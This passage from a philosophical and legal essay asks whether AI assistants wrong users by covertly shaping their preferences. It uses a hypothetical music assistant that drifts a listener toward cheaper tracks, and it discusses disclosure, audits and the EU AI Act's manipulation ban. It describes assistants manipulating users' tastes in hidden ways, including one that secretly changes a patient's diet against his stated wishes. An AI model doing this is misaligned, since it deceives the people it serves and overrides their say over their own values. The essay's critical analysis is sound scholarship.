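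Openness alone does not make influence legitimate, as Zaire's baby advertisements show, and influence without it is not always wrong, as with the café that changes its customers' tastes. The difference may lie in what people are entitled to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people. Everyone expects an advertiser to be partial, but an assistant invites people to rely on it to choose for them. If it then steers their tastes for the company's benefit, it breaks terms that an advertiser never agreed to. This probably best explains what went wrong in Mara's case, although it depends on what the company promised and what its users reasonably understood.

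### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In her essay series *The Value Change Problem*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann tries to say in general which changes in a person's values are acceptable. She calls these changes legitimate, and she judges legitimacy by how a change came about, regardless of what the person ends up valuing.

Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a concert a friend took him to, but he has an inkling that there is something in jazz he cannot yet hear. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but eventually he appreciates the music as deeply as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Because both end up with the same taste, the difference between them cannot be that one has better taste.

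Ammann explains the difference by how much the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. He also began with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value he could not yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and took away her control.

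A third character, Finley, is closer to Mara. A recommender shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley had no inkling to follow, and the company's interests shaped the recommendations, but nobody used anything like the cult's methods. Mara directed her change even less than Finley did, because Finley at least knew about the new passion and could have wondered where it came from. Mara could still have changed course, but she lacked the knowledge that would have prompted her to do so.

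One objection to Ammann's account comes from ordinary changes in values. People who move to a new city or start a new job often take on the values of those around them without expecting to and without much control over it, and we rarely think anything has gone wrong. Ammann can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees and that these cases fall somewhere in the middle. That is plausible, but most changes of taste may fall there too, including those that AI systems cause, and her account would then settle few of the disputed cases.

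Another difficulty is that some good changes cannot be stopped halfway. A person might knowingly choose a treatment that will alter her outlook and that she cannot safely interrupt. If she would endorse the change both now and later, it seems harsh to call it illegitimate just because she could not turn back. Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out changes that are good from various points of view. She would even reject a magic button that made everyone peaceful. She thinks it is worth forgoing such benefits to avoid much worse outcomes.

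A person can also choose, step by step, to give up the ability to choose. A gambler might freely install a betting app, turn on its notifications, and find it a little harder to stop each night. He directed every step, at least at first, and could have changed course for a long time. Ammann's standard would need to apply to the whole process, and someone would have to determine when he lost control of it.

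In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann describes how an assistant could narrow people's tastes without any malice. An assistant that has to guess what its user wants can improve its guesses by learning more about her or by making her easier to predict. For example, it might get her to ask for a burger and fries every time, instead of sometimes wanting something new. A researcher replying to the essay objects that most recommenders instead choose whatever is most likely to get an immediate response, and that this can make people less predictable later, as with clickbait. When tastes do become more uniform, this is often unintended, like television's effect on people's habits.

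The same reply argues that even a company that wanted only to serve its users would have to tell its system which changes count as legitimate, and nobody can yet specify this precisely. One proposal is to judge a system's actions by the preferences the user would have had without it. Without the assistant, Mara would probably still love jazz, so her drift away from it would count against the assistant. But the proposal also rules out good changes that would not have happened without the system, and it requires choosing one of the many ways her life could have gone without an assistant.

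Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is also wrong. A society that kept people from pursuing new interests would be authoritarian, even if they were content with the interests they had. She draws on Mill's point that we have often been mistaken about what is valuable and should protect our ability to change our minds. An AI system could restrict people in this way on a small scale. In her example, George asks his assistant to suggest a hobby. If it considers only what he already values, he is less likely to discover anything that would change him.

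An assistant with a record of Daniel asleep at a jazz concert would have concluded that he dislikes jazz and kept it away from him, and he would never have become the listener he wanted to be. As long as the assistant is one influence among many, failing to suggest jazz is different from preventing him from hearing it, since he could still buy a concert ticket. That distinction becomes less convincing as the assistant takes over more of what he hears, reads and does, because something had to give him the inkling that led him to his second concert. A designer who tried to protect Mara by holding her to her January taste would make the same mistake, and would also keep her from music she might have looked for herself.

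## Whether autonomy justifies limits when users end up better off by their own standard

Mara likes her new music, does not mind how she came to like it, and would not go back. Anyone who wants to limit her assistant on grounds of autonomy has to show that the company wronged her anyway, and that the wrong is serious enough to act on. The argument has four premises:

1. People have a claim to take part in forming their own preferences.
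2. Someone who covertly shapes a person's preferences violates that claim, even if the person welcomes the result.
3. The violation is serious enough to justify limits.
4. The limits would not interfere with people's autonomy more than they protect it.

If Mara has a claim to choose her own tastes, other people owe her that choice. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch 2023) distinguishes autonomy as part of a good life from autonomy as a constraint on what others may do. The argument for limits depends on the constraint, because someone could agree that Mara's life would be better if she had chosen her own tastes and still deny that a music company owes her that.

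The claim also has to be modest. If it required Mara to form all her tastes herself, parents would violate it just by playing music that their children came to like. It is more plausible that people who set out to change her tastes, or who knowingly go on changing them, should leave her a chance to notice and respond, as the friend who plays her his records already does.

### Whether autonomy matters apart from welfare

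In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) argues that people value autonomy too highly. She thinks they reason so badly that freedom to choose often does them more harm than good. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, require people to save more, and limit how much debt they can run up. In one of her examples, a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he ignores a warning, a bystander should grab his arm, and hardly anyone would call that disrespectful. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are similar. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults smoked despite public education and high prices, and smokers typically wish they had never started. She would decide when to interfere by weighing the benefits against the harms, including people's resentment at being controlled.

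By her own standard, Mara has almost nothing to complain about, because she enjoys her music more and feels no resentment. If autonomy matters only because people who run their own lives usually do better, it doesn't matter in cases like hers, where someone has done better without it.

But Conly's argument relies on people having goals that interference can help them reach. The man with the antifreeze, for example, does not want to be poisoned. Conly rejects objective theories of welfare and says that paternalism should serve people's own values. She also holds that people have some definite ends that stay the same while biases lead them to choose the wrong means. Her argument doesn't help with an assistant that changes someone's ends. A cost-benefit analysis can count Mara's year as a success only by using the taste that the assistant gave her. Conly has a good case against a right to choose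 bad means to one's own ends, but the first premise is about the ends themselves.

Someone could extend her position to say that it doesn't matter which ends people have, as long as they satisfy them. Suppose an assistant gradually turned a contented Methodist into an equally contented Buddhist without her noticing. Neither life is worse than the other, but most people would think she should have had a say. That reaction is hard to explain by her welfare alone.

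Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy offers one explanation. According to Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*, the theory holds that an autonomous life requires the capacity to run one's life, an adequate range of options, and independence (freedom from coercion and manipulation). Mara had the first two. Raz treated independence as a separate requirement because autonomy is "in part a social ideal" and concerns how people should treat one another. On this view, a person with every option she could want still lacks something if someone else is secretly steering her among them. Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so he had preference formation in mind as well as choice.

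Raz's theory doesn't fully answer Conly, though. Raz thought people in societies like ours need autonomy to prosper. Conly could accept this and add autonomy to her list of benefits, where a large enough gain in something else would outweigh it. Raz also thought autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good. If so, it is hard to see what a user loses when an assistant quietly removes his taste for something worthless. Enoch's chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this condition on autonomy's value is too strong.

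Kantian ethics provides a reason for limits that does not depend on how well Mara's life goes. Thomas Hill takes Kant's duty of respect to imply that people should reason with others instead of manipulating them. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator makes someone's capacity to act for reasons serve the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the manipulation is for the target's own good, because the manipulator still imposes the goal of making her happy. In Mara's case, the company used her responses to music to reduce its costs.

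Conly replies to such arguments that judging people's abilities accurately and helping them accordingly is not disrespectful. This is a good defense of the bystander but not of the company, which never judged that Mara was bad at choosing music and wasn't trying to help her.

So people seem to have a claim to take part in forming their preferences, but its strength varies with what is at stake. In a draft paper on beliefs, Enoch contrasts choosing a pension with choosing a romantic partner. All that matters about a pension is getting a good one, so someone who leaves the choice to an expert may be exercising her autonomy. With a partner, it also matters who chooses. For most people, choosing what to listen to while cooking is more like choosing a pension.

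Mara never thinks about her autonomy, but that is no objection. Wall observes in *Autonomy and Options* that most people who achieve autonomy do so by pursuing other things, and later take satisfaction in having lived on their own terms.

### Whether a welcome change can wrong someone

No playlist is neutral, so something was always going to shape Mara's taste. There is no version of her with uninfluenced taste to compare with who she was in December. It may therefore seem odd to complain about this influence.

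The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. The other passengers' accidental bumps do not excuse what Jones did. But Jones's rival misses his interview, while Mara has lost nothing she minds losing, so her case needs a further argument.

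Enoch offers an autonomy-based objection that applies even when the influence is kind. Suppose a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. A cafeteria owner knows that people tend to take the food at eye level, so she puts the bacon somewhere else to help him. He could still easily take it, so the decision is his, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Leaving it fits his deepest commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation. Enoch thinks something is still missing, because the man kept to his commitments largely thanks to where the owner put the bacon, not because the decision was his. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. For Enoch, full autonomy requires that a person's life fit her commitments because she is in charge of it.

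This describes Mara fairly well. She could open the catalogue whenever she liked, and her listening suits her. But an explanation of why it suits her would be seriously incomplete without the assistant. Enoch's account does not need an untouched baseline, because it depends on what best explains the outcome. If the owner had put the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason, the effect on the customer would be the same, but we would seldom mention the shelf when explaining what he chose for lunch. Her intention makes the bacon's placement a more important part of the explanation. The complaint against Mara's company likewise becomes stronger once its staff know about the drift and keep it going.

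Enoch was writing mainly about influences on choices, whereas Mara's assistant changed the preferences behind her choices. He notes that even deep commitments change and that only some of these changes reduce autonomy, but he leaves aside which ones do. Background music now fits Mara's preferences, and those preferences are as much hers as anyone's are. But if the bacon case is convincing, that fit isn't enough, because she had no real part in deciding that the music would fit.

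Enoch thinks all effective nudges fall short of full autonomy in almost any context, but that they are wrong only when the people involved owe each other something better. In his example, one partner waits until after a good dinner to suggest a vacation, because the other gives way more easily then. Partners usually owe each other more openness than that, but it is still acceptable for them to smile when they ask.

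A person can also wrong someone without making her worse off. Suppose a surgeon repairing a woman's hernia also removes a mole she has always disliked, without asking her. The wound heals well, and she is delighted when she finds out. He has still wronged her, because the decision was hers to make. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so she would probably explain this case by the patient's right over her own body. On Gibert's view, Mara's supporters have to say which right the company infringed.

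The comparison with an employee who goes beyond his instructions suggests a more plausible right, that someone she relies on to choose for her should not use that position to change her for his own purposes without telling her. She can't claim a right to keep her January taste, because nobody has a right to unchanging tastes. Relying on the first right makes the second premise narrower but more believable.

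The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and she argues that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation. Her example is courtship, which involves a good deal of it. But two people on a first date expect each other to show off a little, and either can laugh about it or leave, whereas Mara did not know that the company was influencing her taste. Buss's example shows that people can accept some manipulation, which is compatible with their having a claim against it that they are free to waive.

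### Unchecked power used kindly

One can also object to the power that the company had over Mara, however it used that power. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, takes this approach. Republicans think a person is free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her, and they call being subject to such power domination. The clearest example in Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) is Roman slaves, who were unfree "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". A slave with a kind master might do as he pleased for years, but only as long as the master allowed it.

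Mara's year ended well for her, but little except the company's own interests ensured that. Her neighbor uses the same assistant and still loves jazz, yet the company has the same power over him. The republican complaint therefore differs from the second premise, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste having changed. It also supports a different kind of limit. A republican would want outsiders to be able to inspect what the company does and users to be able to stop it, rather than a ban on particular changes. The complaint also explains why Mara's satisfaction doesn't settle the matter, since being satisfied doesn't protect her from the company's power.

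Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject notes, and someone can suffer it even if nobody has total power over her. The republican argument can therefore apply to a music subscriber, even though she can cancel and a slave could not. A music service that Mara could replace in an afternoon has very little power over her. An assistant that ran much more of her life would have more, as it would on Oshana's view of autonomy, especially if moving to another one took months. The republican argument becomes stronger as an assistant takes on a larger role in someone's life, whether or not it has changed her.

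Republican theorists disagree about what counts as a check on power. Some think power is acceptable if something forces those who hold it to act in the interests of the people subject to it. If Mara's interests are just her preferences, the company can pass this test by changing her preferences to suit itself. Others think power is acceptable if enforceable rules constrain it from outside. That test works better here, because the company can't pass it simply by making users satisfied.

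Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to republicanism but disputes the role it gives to this kind of freedom in deciding what the state should do. A simpler worry is that almost everyone, including any charming friend, has some unchecked power to influence other people. To avoid condemning all of it, republicans have to focus on power that is large and hard to escape, and an ordinary music app may not have that kind of power.

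### Weighing a small wrong against a large benefit

If Mara has suffered a small wrong and received a large benefit, the benefit may matter more. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A more common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but other considerations can defeat or outweigh that presumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would approve.

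Enoch also thinks that losing autonomy matters little when the choice is trivial. If a cafeteria owner nudges customers toward one brand of chocolate and they hardly care which they eat, they lose some autonomy, but that autonomy is worth little or nothing. Much of what a music service does is like this.

But a benefit can justify a wrong only if there was no better way to get it. If the interrogator could have found the bomb by asking, he should have asked. Mara's company could have messaged her in March to ask. She might have told it to carry on, and then secrecy gained her nothing. If she would have told it to stop, she got the extra enjoyment only because the company gave her no chance to refuse. Her claim to take part matters most in that situation, and somewhat better evenings do not seem enough to override it.

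Under Pettigrew's revised test, a sufficiently intense satisfaction would nearly always outweigh Mara's earlier objection. Someone who accepts that she has a claim can require a larger benefit to override it without treating the claim as absolute. Suppose a man with heart disease has repeatedly told his assistant that he will not change his diet. After honest persuasion fails, the assistant secretly brings him to love vegetables, and he lives ten years longer. Reasonable people will disagree about this case, and their answers may depend on who changed his tastes and how. A doctor who secretly gave him a drug to change his appetite would be in serious trouble, but a wife who achieved the same thing with better recipes probably would not.

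One can also defend limits by considering everyone who uses the assistant. A company cannot know in advance which users will be glad of the change. If the law allows covert shaping whenever it turns out well, companies will try it on people for whom it turns out badly. This is a good reason for a limit, but it relies partly on those users' welfare, so it doesn't show that the wrong to Mara would justify a limit by itself.

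Raz's own view of the law makes that harder to show. His chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) argues that the law may use coercion only to prevent harm, although the state may use other means to maintain the conditions that autonomy requires. Whether the law may use coercion to protect Mara therefore depends on what counts as harm. Penner quotes Raz as saying that one can harm a person by frustrating "the projects and relationships he has set upon". If Mara was training to play the saxophone, the drift may have harmed her in this sense even if she no longer minds. If she only wanted something to listen to after work, she had no project to frustrate. Raz's principle would then make heavy penalties hard to defend on her behalf, but would leave room for milder measures.

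The wrong to Mara is probably serious enough to support a light requirement on the company, such as telling users about a drift it knows about. Banning the assistant for her sake would be hard to defend.

### Whether the limits would be paternalistic

Opponents of limits often call them paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. A rule against saving money by secretly changing users' tastes would not override any decision Mara made, since she never chose the change. The reason for the rule also need not be her welfare. A law against opening other people's letters protects everyone's mail, even that of people who would have been better off if someone had read it.

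Republicans can also reply that a law can interfere with people without dominating them. If citizens can contest and control the law through democratic procedures, it is not an unchecked power over them.

The rule would limit users' choices even if it applied only to the company. Conly prefers banning the production of cigarettes to punishing smokers, which she notes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls "impure paternalism", but smokers would still lose their cigarettes. Similarly, a law that stopped every assistant from changing tastes would prevent Mara from using one to change her own. Enoch imagines breaking his diet for a fancy dessert and his son taking it away. The son is helping him live by his own commitments, but he is also overriding Enoch's decision. A limit that users cannot set aside would similarly override their decisions, even when it helped them live by their own commitments.

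Limits are therefore easiest to reconcile with autonomy when users can waive them, but even then they can be a burden. If an assistant had to ask Mara's permission for every adjustment, she would soon stop reading the questions. Conly says she does not want to evaluate every food additive herself, because she would rather think about things that interest her. Some people use a music assistant for the same reason.

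A rule should also not make people's choices harder so that they can exercise more autonomy. Enoch considers whether the cafeteria should put the bacon at eye level so that his kosher customer gets full credit for resisting it. He replies that we usually shouldn't aim at autonomy directly. An assistant that made Mara struggle with difficult music for the sake of her autonomy would make a similar mistake. A limit should ensure that she can have a say without forcing her to.

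Regulators may also be tempted to use the charge of manipulation against tastes they look down on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people can use the idea that manipulation undermines choice to override the choices of others, especially those outside the elite. An official who dislikes background music may easily believe that nobody would listen to it freely. One safeguard is to imagine the opposite drift. A rule based on autonomy should apply equally if an assistant secretly led a fan of background music toward difficult jazz because jazz was cheaper.

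### What Mara's consent can change

Suppose Mara asks her assistant to make her like vegetables. It suggests recipes, starting with roasted carrots and working up to kale, and by autumn she looks forward to dinner. This is shaping, and it may work partly because she doesn't notice each step. But her request is a large part of why her taste changed, so banning this service to protect her autonomy would also restrict it. Enoch thinks people who nudge themselves, for example by leaving their chocolate in the department office, fall slightly short of full autonomy, since it would be a greater achievement to keep the chocolate nearby and eat it in moderation. But he thinks such nudges are typically not wrong at all, and he says the same of many open nudges that people consent to.

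Her request does not permit everything that might work. She asked only to like vegetables, so the assistant may not frighten her with false claims about meat or put her off her mother's cooking. She also hasn't agreed to let it steer her to one brand of frozen peas for a commission. She should be able to stop, too. The case would be harder if she had asked the assistant in advance to ignore any later request to stop, because both requests would be hers and people disagree about whether the earlier one should bind her.

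Now suppose that Mara never asked for anything, but clicked "I agree" on terms of service that let the company "personalize and improve" her experience. Her click justifies changing her taste much less than a request would. She agreed to let the assistant choose music, but a reasonable person would not take the terms to mean that it would change her taste to reduce the company's costs. Similarly, a patient who signs a form agreeing to "treatment" has not agreed to every operation that might benefit her.

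Enoch imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance that welcomes people to "the nudging cafeteria" and says that the salads are at eye level, the fries are just below, and customers may use two plates. A customer who reads it knows what the cafeteria is trying to do and how to get around it. A music service could be just as clear: "Over time we may lead you toward music that costs us less. You can turn this off here." If Mara read that and left the setting on, most of the objection would disappear.

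Consent can still be defective when people have few alternatives. Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) examines consent that rests on preferences people have adapted to restricted options. If every music service imposed the same clause, Mara's agreement might show only that she wanted music. But everyone's options are restricted in some way. If that alone invalidated consent, very little consent would count, and officials could overrule almost any choice. The problem is more serious when companies have unfairly removed the alternatives, or when someone cannot reasonably do without the service.

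If the company tells Mara everything in December and she shrugs, her shrug can count as permission for the future, and it may mean that she wants no apology. But it can't count as permission for what happened in the spring. Similarly, if someone borrows a neighbor's car without asking and the neighbor later says not to worry about it, they have no quarrel, but the borrower still wasn't entitled to take the car. The assistant had also already changed Mara by the time she shrugged. A company therefore shouldn't plan on getting her permission afterward, though nobody should dismiss her response for that reason or try to talk her into feeling wronged.

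Profit matters less than it may seem. On Renzo's account, the company used Mara's agency for its own ends, and the savings make this easy to see. But if the company had saved nothing, and its staff had sincerely believed that tired people should listen to easier music, they would still have imposed their goal on her without asking. Profit makes the complaint worse because it gives the company a reason to continue if the change stops suiting her, and a reason not to tell her. If Mara knows about the profit and agrees anyway, the profit is no objection.

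### When millions come to share one taste

Suppose every user of the service gives clear and informed consent, and millions of them move from many kinds of music to the same smooth background tracks. They are all happier, and nobody has deceived or manipulated them, but some people would still think something has gone wrong.

One reason is that people's options depend on what others like. Imagine a town where 200 people go regularly to the only jazz club, which needs 150 to stay open. If AI assistants lead a third of them, with their consent, to prefer quiet evenings with background music, about 133 remain and the club closes. The remaining regulars still like jazz as much as ever but have lost the place where they heard it, and a teenager who would have discovered jazz there never will. The people who left could not consent to the closure on behalf of those who stayed.

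Raz's theory covers this kind of loss because it makes an adequate range of options a condition of autonomy, and many valuable options exist only where enough people keep them going. In a passage that Penner quotes, Raz wrote that providing many collective goods is "constitutive of the very possibility of autonomy". A town without a jazz club can still offer an adequate range, since theaters, choirs and football clubs give people plenty of ways to make a life of their own. The worry becomes serious when many pursuits are lost at once.

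Another reason comes from Mill, who feared that a society could make its members alike and leave them incapable of strong feeling. His target was partly paternalistic legislation, so he would have worried about regulators prescribing tastes as well as companies doing so. Conly replies that Mill misunderstood human psychology, because people want to be like those around them even when nobody pressures them. She argues that they may need help to resist, and that government can provide it, for example through education. If she is right, uniform tastes are not good evidence that someone has imposed them. But her reply also gives some support to people who want assistants to counteract conformity, since an assistant could strengthen people's existing tendency to conform.

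The company's power over so many people's tastes is a separate concern. Suppose it could move millions of listeners to any style it chose, and happened to give each one a different style. Tastes would vary widely, but a republican would object to that power just as much.

Whether assistants make tastes more uniform is an empirical question. A system that adapts to each listener might make tastes more varied, while one that favors whatever is cheapest to supply might make them more alike. The argument about options applies only if tastes become uniform enough to threaten other people's options.

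If it is, the interest at stake is collective, in that no single listener has a right that others go on liking jazz or can remove the problem by consenting. Telling Mara about her own drift would not help either, because she could accept it and the club would still close. But this interest does not seem to require a third basic value besides welfare and autonomy. The remaining jazz fans have lost something they enjoyed, which is a loss of welfare, and the teenager has lost an option, which matters for autonomy on Raz's theory. Only someone who thinks variety is good even when it benefits nobody needs a separate justification, and it would be hard to persuade people to give up music they prefer for the sake of variety alone.

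## Which limits the two justifications support in law and company policy

If the company owes Mara something short of withdrawing its assistant, lawmakers and companies could choose among at least six kinds of limit.

| Limit | Which justification supports it | Would it have helped Mara? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing sponsors and known drift | Both for sponsors, mainly autonomy for drift | Yes, if the notice covers the drift |
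| User controls and resets | Mainly autonomy | Only if something prompted her to use them |
| No covert optimizing for changed preferences | Autonomy | Only if the system was aiming at the change |
| No shaping for a third party's benefit | Both | Only if the rule also covers the company's own savings |
| Limits on training for later approval | Both | Partly |
| Audits of long-term effects | Both | Indirectly, by revealing the drift |

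### Disclosure and user controls

A sponsor label improves welfare if it leads people to discount a biased recommendation and avoid a bad purchase. The labels and warning in the book experiment had little detectable effect, so the welfare case for labels is weak. The autonomy case is stronger, because a person who reads the label and buys anyway has at least decided knowing a relevant fact. A useful label would also explain how the assistant favors the sponsor, for example that it describes rival products without enthusiasm.

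No sponsor paid for Mara's background music, so a sponsor label would never have appeared. She needed a notice about the drift, such as "Since January, the share of jazz in your selection has fallen from 80 to 30 percent. The new tracks cost us less. Do you want to continue, go back or hear a mix?" Sending such a notice is easy, but it is harder to decide how much drift should trigger one without sending too many. The company could also write a notice that is accurate but discourages objections, such as "You're discovering smoother sounds."

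Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out another weakness of disclosure, which is that people have no shared experience to argue about when an AI system steers each of them differently. They can argue together about a warning that a health agency puts on every bottle of soda, but a general notice that an AI system "may contain nudges" would be as pointless as a cookie banner. Companies could partly make up for this by publishing figures on how their users' listening is changing overall.

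Controls let the user redirect the influence herself. She might turn off adaptation, tell the assistant what to aim for, or reset it so that it forgets what it has learned. They also improve welfare when someone is unhappy with the service, like the companion users who came to want more of something they enjoyed less. Mara would not have used them, because nothing seemed wrong. A reset in December would also clear the assistant's memory without changing her preferences. If she skipped the jazz it then played, it could soon return to background music. The company could instead save her January settings and offer them to her occasionally, but it would have to store more data about her.

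Relying on controls gives users more work. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes this criticism of the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed in November 2026. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner.

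### Limits on what a system aims for

A ban on covertly optimizing for changed preferences would apply to systems that gain by changing their users' preferences without telling them. Suppose a listener finishes 60 percent of jazz tracks and 50 percent of smooth ones, but would finish 80 percent of smooth tracks after six months of hearing them. Over a year, she would finish an average of 65 percent of tracks if the system played only smooth ones, compared with 60 percent if it played only jazz. A system that plans a year ahead will therefore play smooth tracks, even though she finishes fewer of them for the first six months, while one that plans a single song ahead will keep playing jazz. An auditor could look for systems that lower completion rates now in order to change a listener's preferences and raise the rates later.

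Autonomy supports such a ban in general, but welfare doesn't, because the change might be good for the listener. The ban might not cover Mara's case. She skipped smoother tracks less often from the start, so a system that didn't plan ahead could have drifted toward them too. To protect her, the rule would also have to require a company that learns its system is changing users' tastes to tell them or stop. The ban's main drawback is that planning ahead can be useful, for example to introduce people to music that takes time to appreciate. An exemption for users who ask for this would preserve most of the benefit.

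Both justifications support a ban on shaping preferences for a third party's benefit. A record label that pays to change listeners' tastes is using them for its own ends, and it has little reason to care whether the new taste suits them. But a third party usually means someone other than the company, so the ban probably wouldn't cover Mara's case, where the company kept the savings itself. A broader rule would forbid an assistant from favoring tracks for any financial reason that the user doesn't know about. This would have protected Mara if the savings caused the drift, but not if her skips did. Users would bear part of the cost, since cheap music helps keep subscriptions cheap and sponsors pay for services that some people could not otherwise afford.

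Restrictions on training models to win users' later approval would address the incentive Williams and colleagues demonstrated with simulated users. A developer could refuse to train a model on ratings the model may have influenced, or ask people outside the conversation to judge its responses. Welfare supports such restrictions when users approve because they are misinformed, as with the imaginary booking. Autonomy supports them even when users are well informed, because they remove an incentive to manufacture approval. The restrictions would help Mara only if they also covered skips and finished songs, the measures of approval her assistant learned from.

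But later approval is often the better guide. A student may resent a demanding tutor in October and be grateful in May, and someone who took financial advice can judge it better after a year. A developer who used only immediate reactions would again reward clickbait. It therefore makes sense for developers to keep ratings of how advice turned out and exclude ratings that rest on a taste the system gave the user, although they will often find it hard to tell the two apart.

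### Audits of long-term effects

An audit could include the step missing from the Netflix experiment. A music service would give some randomly chosen users a selection that does not adapt to them. After several months, it would offer everyone the same music for two weeks to see whether the groups still chose differently. Auditors could then tell the users what had happened and ask whether they objected.

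Such an audit would detect losses of welfare and give outsiders the kind of check on the company's power that republicans want. It would not undo anything for Mara, but the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the drift, so a duty to disclose known drift would apply.

Such an audit has considerable drawbacks. Users in the comparison group get a less helpful service, auditors need access to sensitive records, and the product may have changed by the time they finish. Small companies might not be able to afford the audit. These drawbacks are easier to justify for an assistant that millions of people use every day than for a new music app.

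### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The first draft covered only "subliminal techniques", and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission explained how to apply it that month in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The ban applies only to systems that meet all four of its conditions.

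| Condition | How the Commission explains it | Mara's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Covers both the companies that provide systems and those that use them | Met |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | No one has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn it in training | Arguable |
| The technique materially distorts behavior | The person is much less able to make an informed decision and makes one she would not otherwise have made | Arguable |
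| The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and may fall on someone else | Not met |

Mara's assistant might count as using a subliminal technique. The Commission includes influence when a person is unaware of its effects on her "value- and opinion-formation", which seems to fit Mara's case. But most of its examples are images or sounds too faint or brief to notice, and Mara heard every track. The assistant might instead count as purposefully manipulative if it was designed or objectively aimed to influence her in a way that undermined her autonomy. Incidental influence would not count as long as the company had taken precautions against any likely significant harm.

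It is also uncertain whether this case meets the condition about distorted behavior. The Commission thinks that people make an informed decision only if they understand how the system may affect their behavior, and Mara did not. The company could reply that she made no decision she would otherwise have avoided, because she already liked background music when she chose it.

The lawyer would not need to win that argument, because the assistant has caused no significant harm. The Commission asks officials to consider how severe, widespread and lasting a harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Two of its examples resemble Mara's case. A music platform that detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match is outside the ban, because its users "are just listening to music" and nothing leads them to depression or anxiety. The comparison is imperfect, because the platform follows people's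 moods and does not change their tastes. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking does covertly change what they do. It is also outside the ban, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs any temporary distress.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) suggested that the guidelines could permit covert manipulation for the user's benefit, and the smoking example supports that reading. The article wrongly says that the ban requires an intention to cause harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces an explanatory passage from the Act, makes clear that no such intention is necessary and that harms can count if they accumulate over time. Accumulation matters for someone whose dependence on a companion chatbot slowly worsens, but not for Mara, who has no small harms to accumulate.

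Harm to other people counts, but it would be hard to win the argument that millions of listeners like Mara cause significant financial harm to jazz musicians. The Commission's examples of harm to groups include violence, radicalization and financial exclusion, which are very different from losing an audience. The Commission also wants officials to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

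Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but it does not require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, since people in these groups may be less able to protect themselves. As far as we know from the story, Mara does not belong to any of these groups. Neither does a lonely adult who becomes attached to a chatbot, because the Commission treats loneliness as something anyone may experience. That adult would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

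The Commission cites both autonomy and well-being as reasons for these bans. It wants to prevent systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is close to Renzo's objection to manipulation. But the ban in Article 5(1)(a) requires significant harm as well as an attack on autonomy. That requirement seems reasonable for fines this large, and it fits Raz's view that the law may use coercion only to prevent harm. Any protection for a satisfied user who suffers no such harm therefore has to come from a milder rule.

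National authorities enforce the bans and can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, but satisfied users rarely will. Article 5 now also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an online guide to the Act. The guide still lists material distortion and significant harm among the conditions for the ban on manipulation, so the change does not help Mara.

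### The Digital Fairness Act

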